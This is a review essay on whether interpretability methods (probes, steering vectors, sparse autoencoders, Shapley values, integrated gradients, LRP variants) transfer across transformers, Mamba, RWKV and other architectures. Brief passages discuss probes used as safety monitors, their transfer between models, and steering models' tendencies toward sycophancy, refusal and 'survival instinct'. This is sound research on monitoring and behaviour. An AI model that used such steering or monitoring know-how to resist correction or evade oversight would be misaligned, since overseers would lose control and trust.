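# Architecture-Specific and General Interpretability Methods: Does a Method Built for One Model Family Transfer to Others?

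## What makes an interpretability method specific or general?

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. It is needed because developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Good test scores are not enough to tell what a network has learned, because two networks can give the same answer on every test input while one uses a rule that also works on other inputs and the other uses a shortcut. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding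 them.

Whether an explanation is useful depends on who wants it. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor diagnosing one patient, who needs a different explanation from an engineer who suspects that a classifier discriminates by race. The paper also distinguishes model-based methods from post hoc methods. Model-based methods restrict a model's form so that people can understand it from the start, which sometimes makes the model less accurate. Post hoc methods extract information from a finished model. Developers of large networks rarely accept restrictions on the model's form, so they mostly have to use post hoc methods. How general a post hoc method is depends on what it requires, since some methods require only the ability to run the network, while others require a component that only certain networks have.

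### Five kinds of network

An architecture is the layout of a network's computation. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across a picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and pooling layers shrink the maps between stages. In AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous, researchers found filters for edges near the input and for increasingly complex patterns in later layers.

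A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes weights over the tokens in view and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the input token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and researchers can study these contributions one at a time. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason transformers suit mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the internal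 computations behind a behaviour.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time, updating a fixed-size memory called the recurrent state instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Recent examples are RWKV and the state-space model Mamba. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains that both restrict the update rule so that developers can train on all positions of a text in parallel. This removed one of the transformer's main advantages over older recurrent designs. Mamba has no attention, but its layers add their outputs to a residual stream, so it holds information in both the residual stream and the recurrent state. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) describe the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of the text so far.

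Diffusion language models differ from GPT-style models mainly in how they generate text. A GPT-style model produces one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts from a sequence of masked tokens, predicts them all at once, keeps some predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. The network that makes the predictions is often still a transformer.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a single large feed-forward network with many smaller ones (the experts), and a router selects a few of them for each token. Designs range from 8 experts per layer to 256 or more. A model can belong to several of these categories at once. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, combines Mamba-2 layers, attention and mixtures of experts, so whether a method works on it may depend on the layer.

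### The basic tools

Most methods for studying a network's internals work on activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it cannot show on its own whether the network uses it.

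A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, they commonly collect pairs of examples with and without the behaviour, such as hallucinated and factual answers, and average the difference in residual stream activations across the pairs.

Single neurons often react to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. It is a small second network trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping few features active at once. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each autoencoder about 16,000 features.

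Activation patching tests whether an activation has a causal effect on a network's output. Researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in some respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Earlier experimenters had replaced activations with zeros or with averages over many inputs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that such replacements can lie outside the range of what the network normally computes.

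### Four levels of access

The least demanding methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a researcher can cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record how far the score for "dog" drops. The drops can then be mapped to show which regions mattered. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, also alters inputs and examines the resulting outputs. These methods work with any architecture, and even with a decision tree or a person following written instructions. However, they show only which parts of the input mattered, not the steps between input and output.

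Other methods need gradients. The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly, which takes one backward pass through the network. All five kinds of network provide gradients because developers train them by gradient descent, but a decision tree does not. Gradients are harder to use in some neural networks. A word cannot change very slightly, so for text researchers take the gradient with respect to the token's vector. A router's choice of experts is all or nothing, so the gradient carries no information about the experts the router did not choose.

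Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need an activation vector at some layer. Every network has such vectors, but the architecture determines which ones are available, and the researcher has to choose among them. In Mamba, the choice is between the residual stream and the recurrent state. In a diffusion model, the same position has a new activation at every denoising step, and the position is masked at some steps and unmasked at others. Wang and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions.

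The methods that assume the most about a model's architecture require specific components. A well-known example is the search for induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that together let a transformer pick up a pattern from earlier in its prompt. Finding them involves examining the attention weights of individual heads, so the method has no direct counterpart in a network without attention. Methods can also depend on components of other architectures. For example, a method that tracks routing decisions requires a model with a router.

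| What the method needs | Convolutional network | Transformer | Mamba | Diffusion language model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over many steps | Yes |
| Gradients | Yes | Yes, for token vectors | Yes, for token vectors | Yes, within one step | Yes, through the selected experts |
| An activation vector | Filter maps | Residual stream | Residual stream or recurrent state | Residual stream, new at each step | Residual stream |
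| Attention heads | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the network is a transformer | Yes, if the network is a transformer |

Some researchers reserve the term "model-agnostic" for the black-box methods in the top row, which use only inputs and outputs, and call all other methods model-specific. They reason that a method that assumes nothing about the inside of a system will still work after an unforeseen change of architecture. Others object that a method can use a system's internals and still apply to new architectures. They think AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) will need general white-box methods of this kind. Defenders of the narrow usage reply that anyone who examines a system's internals expects to find something specific there, and that this expectation makes the method less general. A few assumptions may still be worth making, because one can describe any agent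 as a Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer, but can then prove almost nothing useful about it.

The objectors have the better argument about the wording. Under the narrow usage, a saliency map is model-specific because it needs gradients, although it works on every architecture in the table. The patch-covering method counts as model-agnostic, yet it needs rethinking for sentences, which have no obvious equivalent of a grey square. The access a method needs to a model's internals is a separate property from how widely the method applies. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe access well enough, so "general" and "specific" can describe how widely a method applies.

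### Recipes, trained tools and findings

The claim that a method "transfers" is also ambiguous about what transfers. It may refer to the procedure itself, to a trained tool that the procedure has fitted to one model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, or to a finding about how a model works. Sharkey and colleagues treat the transfer of methods and the transfer of findings as separate open questions. Trained tools should be considered separately too, because a tool fitted to one model can fail on another even when the procedure works on both.

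One example is indirect object identification, a small grammatical task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises the established account of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer that gets roughly 80% of such prompts right. Attention heads called name movers are responsible for the correct name, and others called S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave the task to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which solved about 96% of their prompts.

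The recipe worked on Mamba. For each layer and token position, the two researchers patched in the layer's input from an altered prompt, and the output changed most at layers 0 and 39. They then tested which layers pass information between tokens. Attention does this in a transformer, but Mamba uses a short convolution and the recurrent state, so they had to intervene somewhere new. They chose the input to the convolution, which feeds both. They blocked every layer this way, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every minimal set of unblocked layers they found included layer 39, but only 18% included layer 0. An automatic circuit-finding technique from transformer research also gave usable results after some adaptation.

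The finding from GPT-2 small could not transfer in its original form, because a model without attention heads has no name-mover heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead found evidence of a bottleneck at layer 39. The convolution there shifts information about each name one position forward, and the layer passes its result to the final token. A more abstract version of the finding, such as that the model identifies the name that occurs only once, might hold for both models. How far a finding transfers therefore depends partly on how abstractly it is stated. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that they could delete about half the layers of either model, choosing the least harmful each time, with little loss of accuracy.

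A trained tool can be specific to one layer of one model. For example, two researchers used averages of the activations at a model's layer 39 to replace one name with another in its output. GPT-2 small has only twelve layers, and there is no reason to expect any of them to use the same coordinates as that layer.

Coordinates are the deeper obstacle to transfer, because they can differ even between models with the same layout. Nothing in a residual stream fixes which direction represents which concept, so two training runs can represent the same concept with unrelated directions. Companies that use probes to screen prompts for safety problems therefore have to retrain them when they upgrade the model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests whether unlabelled text is enough to transfer a probe to a new model. The simplest probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred best and matched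 or beat logistic regressions tuned on the original model.

A tool trained on one model can work on another, up to a point, if there is a way to translate between them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned map between the activations of two models. Probes transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but did badly on the datasets for code and language until the researchers retrained them. This is an easy case for transfer because both models are transformers.

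*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) replaces each activation's raw coordinates with its similarity to a shared set of reference examples. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes averaged 84.9 when they moved between models of the same family and 80.8 when they moved between families. The particular model mattered more than the family. Probes transferred from other models averaged only 71.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, which is 16.7 points below a probe trained on that model.

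There is less evidence on whether findings transfer, partly because researchers have tended to study whichever architecture was dominant at the time. Barez and colleagues describe how the field moved from pictures of AlexNet's filters, to single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks and brackets, to a wave of attention studies once transformers arrived. They say current methods still come mostly from work on transformers that generate text token by token. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of mechanistic research had looked at just three model families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. BERT learns by filling in missing words and GPT by predicting the next one, but both are transformers, so the three families cover only two architectures.

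## Should an explanation depend on how the network is built?

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a token or an entry on a loan application, by how much it contributed to a particular output. The methods that do best in tests on transformers and Mamba use rules written for the layers of those architectures, and their scores can change if engineers rearrange a network's internals without changing any of its outputs. This is surprising because attribution seems to be a question about inputs and outputs alone.

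### Shapley values

The most general approach comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. Suppose the features arrive one at a time, in some order, and we record how much the output changes when feature *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of this change over all possible orders. Many orders have the same set *S* of features arriving before *i*, so the average reduces to a sum over subsets:

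$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. With 20 features there are 2^20 subsets, or 1,048,576.

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the researcher has to choose how to replace the absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the usual choices. One is to fill in values from reference data regardless of the present features' values, which can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. Another is to average only over cases consistent with the present features, which is more realistic but requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. The two choices give the same Shapley values only if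 the features are independent.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values without running the model on every subset of features. It runs the model on a sample of subsets, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which features were present. If the regression weights the subsets correctly by size, its coefficients approximate the Shapley values. KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model.

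TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and sums of decision trees, but it is exact. A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. When a test concerns an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each one by the share of training examples that took it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that the algorithm is fast because it descends the tree once, tracking what proportion of all feature subsets would reach each leaf, instead of running the tree once per subset. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size.

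According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to trees × leaves × depth². For 100 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each, that is 100 × 32 × 25 = 80,000. This is a rough count of elementary steps, so it isn't directly comparable to the million subsets above, each of which requires at least one run of the whole model. The paper's formula for the brute-force calculation on trees gives about 67 billion steps for this example with 20 features, so TreeSHAP needs fewer steps by a factor of roughly 840,000, ignoring constants. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later replaced depth² with depth, which reduces the example to 16,000 steps.

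A neural network has no leaves, so none of this speed carries over. KernelSHAP works on any model, but it is of limited use on large inputs. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and a good estimate needs many orders.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Gradients take much less computation, but they describe only what would happen after a tiny change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so a gradient-based score for x would also be zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output.

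Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline should contain no information, such as a black image or, for text, token vectors of all zeros. The score for feature *i* of a network F is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

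Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also makes the scores add up, but it works backwards through the layers. It starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and divides it among the neurons of the layer before. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and so on until it reaches the input. The conservation rule requires the total relevance to stay the same at every layer. For a layer that only computes weighted sums, a neuron's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what each one added:

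$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here x_i is the activation of neuron *i* and w_ij is the weight from *i* to *j*. Implementations add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The calculation takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes dozens or hundreds.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which says that if two networks give the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also reach different weights that produce the same function, and it would be odd to explain the resulting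 networks differently.

Their test case is a pair of tiny networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. For example, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) follows the points (3α, α) to the input (3, 1). Both networks output 0 until α reaches 1/2, after which the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The scores are therefore 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 on both networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports LRP scores of (1.5, −0.5) on f but (2, −1) on g.

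The difference comes from where each network subtracts the 1. In f, the outer unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. If the constant gets no share, the output of 1 is divided in the ratio 3 to −1, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the network has already subtracted the 1 from x₁, so the outer unit receives 2 and −1 and passes back those amounts. Ordinary gradients avoid this problem because, by the chain rule, the gradient computed through any set of intermediate steps equals the gradient of the whole function. LRP replaces gradients with ratios of finite amounts, for which the chain rule does not generally hold.

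Shapley values satisfy the axiom as long as the definition of absence does not depend on the model's internals. TreeSHAP's definition, described above, does depend on them. Suppose that 40 of 100 training examples have features A and B, 10 have only A, 10 have only B and 40 have neither. A tree that predicts 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise can split on A first or B first without changing any prediction. For an example with both features, splitting on A first gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.15, while splitting on B first swaps the scores. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but for a game that depends partly on how the tree is built.

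Satisfying the axiom does not determine which scores are right. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) also shows that integrated gradients give different attributions for the same image when the baseline changes.

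### Adapting LRP to transformers

The LRP formula above divides a sum, so it doesn't cover layers that do something other than add. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes LRP as a set of dedicated backward rules, one for each type of layer. For an activation function that acts on one number at a time, the rule assigns all the relevance to that number. Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by the contents of tokens (the "values"), and both factors depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. Early LRP implementations for transformers covered the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward blocks.

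*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of rules for attention. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between weights and values, then uses an approximation to carry the weights' half back through the softmax. Neither requires much computation. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), AttnLRP can run as a single backward pass that multiplies the input by a gradient, with modified rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers.

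Equal division also breaks implementation invariance. You and colleagues give the example of multiplying 2 × 3 × 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 × 3 first, equal division gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, then splits the pair's share into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network multiplies 3 × 4 first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 8 to each number in both cases.

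You et al. then tested this on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks used a simplified form of attention without a softmax, so its two multiplications can be done in either order with the same result. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while the integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 1. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The experiment therefore shows that AttnLRP depends on the implementation, but not how much this matters in a real language model.

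They also compared attribution scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of short sentences from film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. So integrated gradients, the method that satisfies the axiom, gave scores with no useful relationship to the measured effect of removing a word. On longer film reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25 for the two LRP variants and 0.00 for integrated gradients.

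Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT. You et al. suggest two reasons. When the scores going into a softmax are equal, it still produces equal attention weights, so AttnLRP spreads relevance over tokens that may have had no effect. When the scores are large but similar, AttnLRP's approximation, which is accurate only for small changes, misses the large effect of removing a token.

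### Adapting LRP to Mamba

Mamba has components that the transformer rules do not cover. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from a basic method, input times gradient, and shows mathematically that three of Mamba's components fail to conserve relevance.

The simplest case is SiLU, an activation function that multiplies a number x by σ(x), a value between 0 and 1 that increases with x. At x = 2 the output is about 1.76, but input times gradient gives 2.18, because the gradient also includes the effect of x on σ(x). MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the relevance equals the output, 1.76.

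Next comes the state-space component, which updates the recurrent state. At each token *t* it computes

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

where h is the recurrent state, x the input and y the output. In Mamba, unlike in earlier state-space models, A, B and C depend on the input. An input therefore affects the result both through the state and by changing the coefficients, and the second effect adds surplus relevance. MambaLRP again treats the coefficients as constants.

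Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state-space component by a gate that also depends on the input. Once the other two fixes are in place, this product is quadratic in the input, so input times gradient gives exactly double the correct total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues corrected this by treating half of the product as constant, which halves the relevance and divides it equally between the two factors. This did better in their tests than holding one factor constant.

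In code, these changes amount to marking certain quantities as constants before running an ordinary backward pass. The method therefore takes about as long as input times gradient and much less time than integrated gradients.

To measure faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed parts of the input in order of the scores the explanation gave them. If an explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring parts are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet photographs with a vision version of Mamba, MambaLRP scored 4.715. Integrated gradients scored 1.217, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.209. Plain input times gradient was no better than random. A version of LRP with a rule for normalisation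 layers but none for Mamba's own components scored 2.548.

The rule for the state-space component was by far the most important. Removing it lowered MambaLRP's score from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing the gate rule lowered it to 4.022 and removing the SiLU rule lowered it to 4.618. The simpler LRP version scored well above 0.144, so using an incomplete set of special rules can be worse than using hardly any.

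### Hidden attention in Mamba

Researchers can also bring transformer explanation methods to Mamba by finding something in Mamba that corresponds to attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this by writing out the recurrence above. The state at token *i* contains a contribution from every earlier token *j*, scaled down or up by each coefficient A in between. The output at *i* is thus a weighted sum of all inputs so far, and the weight on input *j* is

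$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Bigr)B_j$$

These weights form a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, like the attention matrix of a transformer. Mamba never computes this matrix when it runs, but researchers can calculate it exactly from the coefficients. Unlike ordinary attention, Mamba has no softmax, so the weights in a row need not add up to 1. Each weight also depends on everything between the two tokens, through the product of coefficients. Mamba also has far more matrices. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads, and each channel produces a separate matrix for every coordinate of its state.

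With these matrices, Ali and colleagues could reuse a transformer method called attention rollout. It averages the matrices in each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much each image patch influenced the final classification. They also adapted a method that combines attention with gradients and LRP scores. This took more work because the attention matrix does not include a Mamba block's convolution or gate. They took gradients at the output of the whole block to cover the gate.

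In the ImageNet test by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, rollout scored 2.427 and the gradient-based version 2.676. Both did about twice as well as integrated gradients but much worse than MambaLRP. The method transferred from transformers to Mamba with its limitations. Attention-based explanations track how positions mix, but by the later layers the vector at a position already contains information from many other tokens. According to You and colleagues, rollout also ignores the values and the feed-forward layers.

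### Rules for operations instead of layers

Writing new rules for each architecture takes time. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the main AttnLRP software supported a short list of transformer families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2, and that each family needed a modified copy of the model's code.

DynamicLRP instead has rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training neural networks already records every operation in a graph so that it can compute gradients, and DynamicLRP goes backwards through the same graph. However, the graph does not store everything LRP needs. The gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to both numbers, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues through the graph until it can reconstruct the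 missing numbers, and then completes the division.

Its 47 rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models, including convolutional networks, transformers for text, images and audio, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. On a vision transformer, it scored 1.46 in a removal test, the same as AttnLRP, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. On VGG16, a convolutional network, it scored 1.77, slightly better than the 1.69 of an established LRP library.

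This is good evidence that LRP does not need a new implementation for every model, but weaker evidence that it does not need architectural knowledge. For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias configured DynamicLRP to behave like AttnLRP and to skip the softmax. They also set γ, a parameter that boosts positive contributions, to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for other linear layers. The choice of γ matters, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) reports that faithfulness deteriorates on three image networks when γ is too low.

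For Mamba, Lee and Millan Arias measured only how many operations had a rule, not whether the resulting explanations were faithful. A rule for each operation may not be enough, because MambaLRP handles two kinds of multiplication differently. It gives all the relevance to one factor in the state-space component but divides it equally at the gate. A tool that identifies both only as multiplications cannot make this distinction. Working with smaller operations does not ensure implementation invariance either, since the order of basic operations changes the scores in the 2 × 3 × 4 example.

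### How much should the axiom count?

The tailored rules outperform integrated gradients in removal tests by a large and fairly consistent margin. The rows below use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Source | Integrated gradients | Tailored LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short review sentences | You and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.83 (AttnLRP), 0.79 (CP-LRP) |
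| BERT, long film reviews | You and colleagues | −0.72 | 6.36 (AttnLRP), 6.75 (CP-LRP) |
| Vision transformer, photographs | Lee and Millan Arias | 0.10 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| Vision Mamba, photographs | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | 1.217 | 4.715 (MambaLRP) |

Sundararajan and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence and distrusted it. A photograph with pixels removed looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the pixels didn't matter. They could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

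The BERT results give some support to their caution. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a token, yet it scored only 0.78 on the short sentences, below AttnLRP, and 3.14 on the long reviews, less than half of AttnLRP's score. This can happen because the removal test takes away many tokens in succession, and a long review may express the same opinion several times, so that no single word matters much. On short sentences, AttnLRP is slightly ahead of the other LRP variant, CP-LRP, when tokens are removed in succession, but CP-LRP is far ahead on agreement with leave-one-out, so it would be rash to choose between them on this evidence. Integrated gradients, however, do badly on both kinds of test, and problems with altered inputs are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, though a different baseline might narrow it.

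The axiom does protect against a real error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie*, examined LRP and several related methods that modify the backward pass, and found that all but one produced explanations that did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Such an explanation cannot be a good account of the network's decision, even if it highlights a sensible part of the image. Those methods predate the rules for attention and Mamba, so the finding may not apply to the newer versions, but it is a good reason to check them.

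Researchers can sometimes manage an explanation's dependence on implementation by agreeing on a convention. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which engineers can merge into the preceding convolution without changing the network's outputs. Merging does change LRP's scores, so researchers merge first by convention. You et al. similarly propose treating a whole attention block as a single unit, so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters. Such conventions make the scores reproducible, but they do not show that the chosen form is the right one.

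Every method involves such choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They conclude that researchers should report the assumptions behind an attribution, including the baseline and any propagation rules, along with the scores.

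On present evidence, the tailored methods are the better choice for explaining why one particular network made a decision. Breaking the axiom is a bigger problem when the aim is to compare architectures. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared the heatmaps of convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision Mamba models with records of where people looked in the same images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. Convolutional networks had diffuse heatmaps that matched human gaze well in general settings, transformers focused on small details, and Mamba matched people well on X-rays but diverged from them on natural images. But each architecture had its own explanation methods. The convolutional networks used class activation maps, which weight a network's filter maps, and the other two used separate versions of LRP. The differences could therefore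 come from the networks or from the methods. Agreement with human gaze also measures only how plausible a heatmap is, since a network may rely on parts of an image that people ignore. Applying integrated gradients to all three architectures as well would help show whether the differences remain when the method is the same.

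## Which transformer tools still work on recurrent language models?

Relevance propagation needs new rules for Mamba's components, but several other transformer tools need few or no changes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested this most directly in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the AAAI conference version of *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. Using Mamba and RWKV, they tried to reproduce published results on steering, reading predictions from intermediate layers, and probing models that give false answers.

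The closest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both were trained on the SlimPajama dataset, which makes it easier to attribute differences between them to the architecture.

### Steering through activations and through the state

Paulo and colleagues steered the models with contrastive activation addition, the usual way of making a steering vector from paired examples. For behaviour *z* and layer ℓ, the steering vector and the intervention are

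$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid\neg z],\qquad h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$$

where *h* is the residual stream and α sets the strength and sign of the change. *GAPS* (2026), a newer method that steers only selected coordinates, still starts from this difference of averages.

The examples were two-option questions about seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appeared once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer, and the activations came from the position of the answer letter.

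The steering formula doesn't depend on attention, so Paulo and colleagues could apply it to Mamba unchanged. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers. At the best layer, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 on Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 on BTLM (for hallucination). These figures are only roughly comparable because the behaviours differ. Steering had little or no effect on some behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal.

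They also compared RWKV with Llama 2, a transformer from Meta, at 7 billion parameters each. RWKV's responses were smaller but steadier, while a larger multiplier did not always have a larger effect on Llama 2. These two models are less well matched, since Meta trained Llama 2 for chat and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV for chat.

Recurrent networks can also be steered through their state. Replacing *h* with the recurrent state in the formula gives a state vector, and adding this vector to the state is called state steering. This worked on both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, probably because changes to the residual stream already affect the state.

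State steering can work with a single intervention, because the state persists from one token to the next. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a state vector once, just before the response. A vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French. Another, contrasting the style of a text message with that of a novel, produced only "U ok?" at a multiplier of 2.

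Later work on hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, helps explain why the state has such control over language and style. A hybrid's attention layers keep a cache of vectors for all earlier tokens, while its recurrent layers keep a state. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave two hybrids an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then deleted either the cache or the state before asking a question. With only the state, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy at answering in the right language. With only the cache, accuracy fell to about 1%, although the models could still name the language when asked. The pattern reversed when the task was to look up a value in a small dictionary, where accuracy was zero with only the state.

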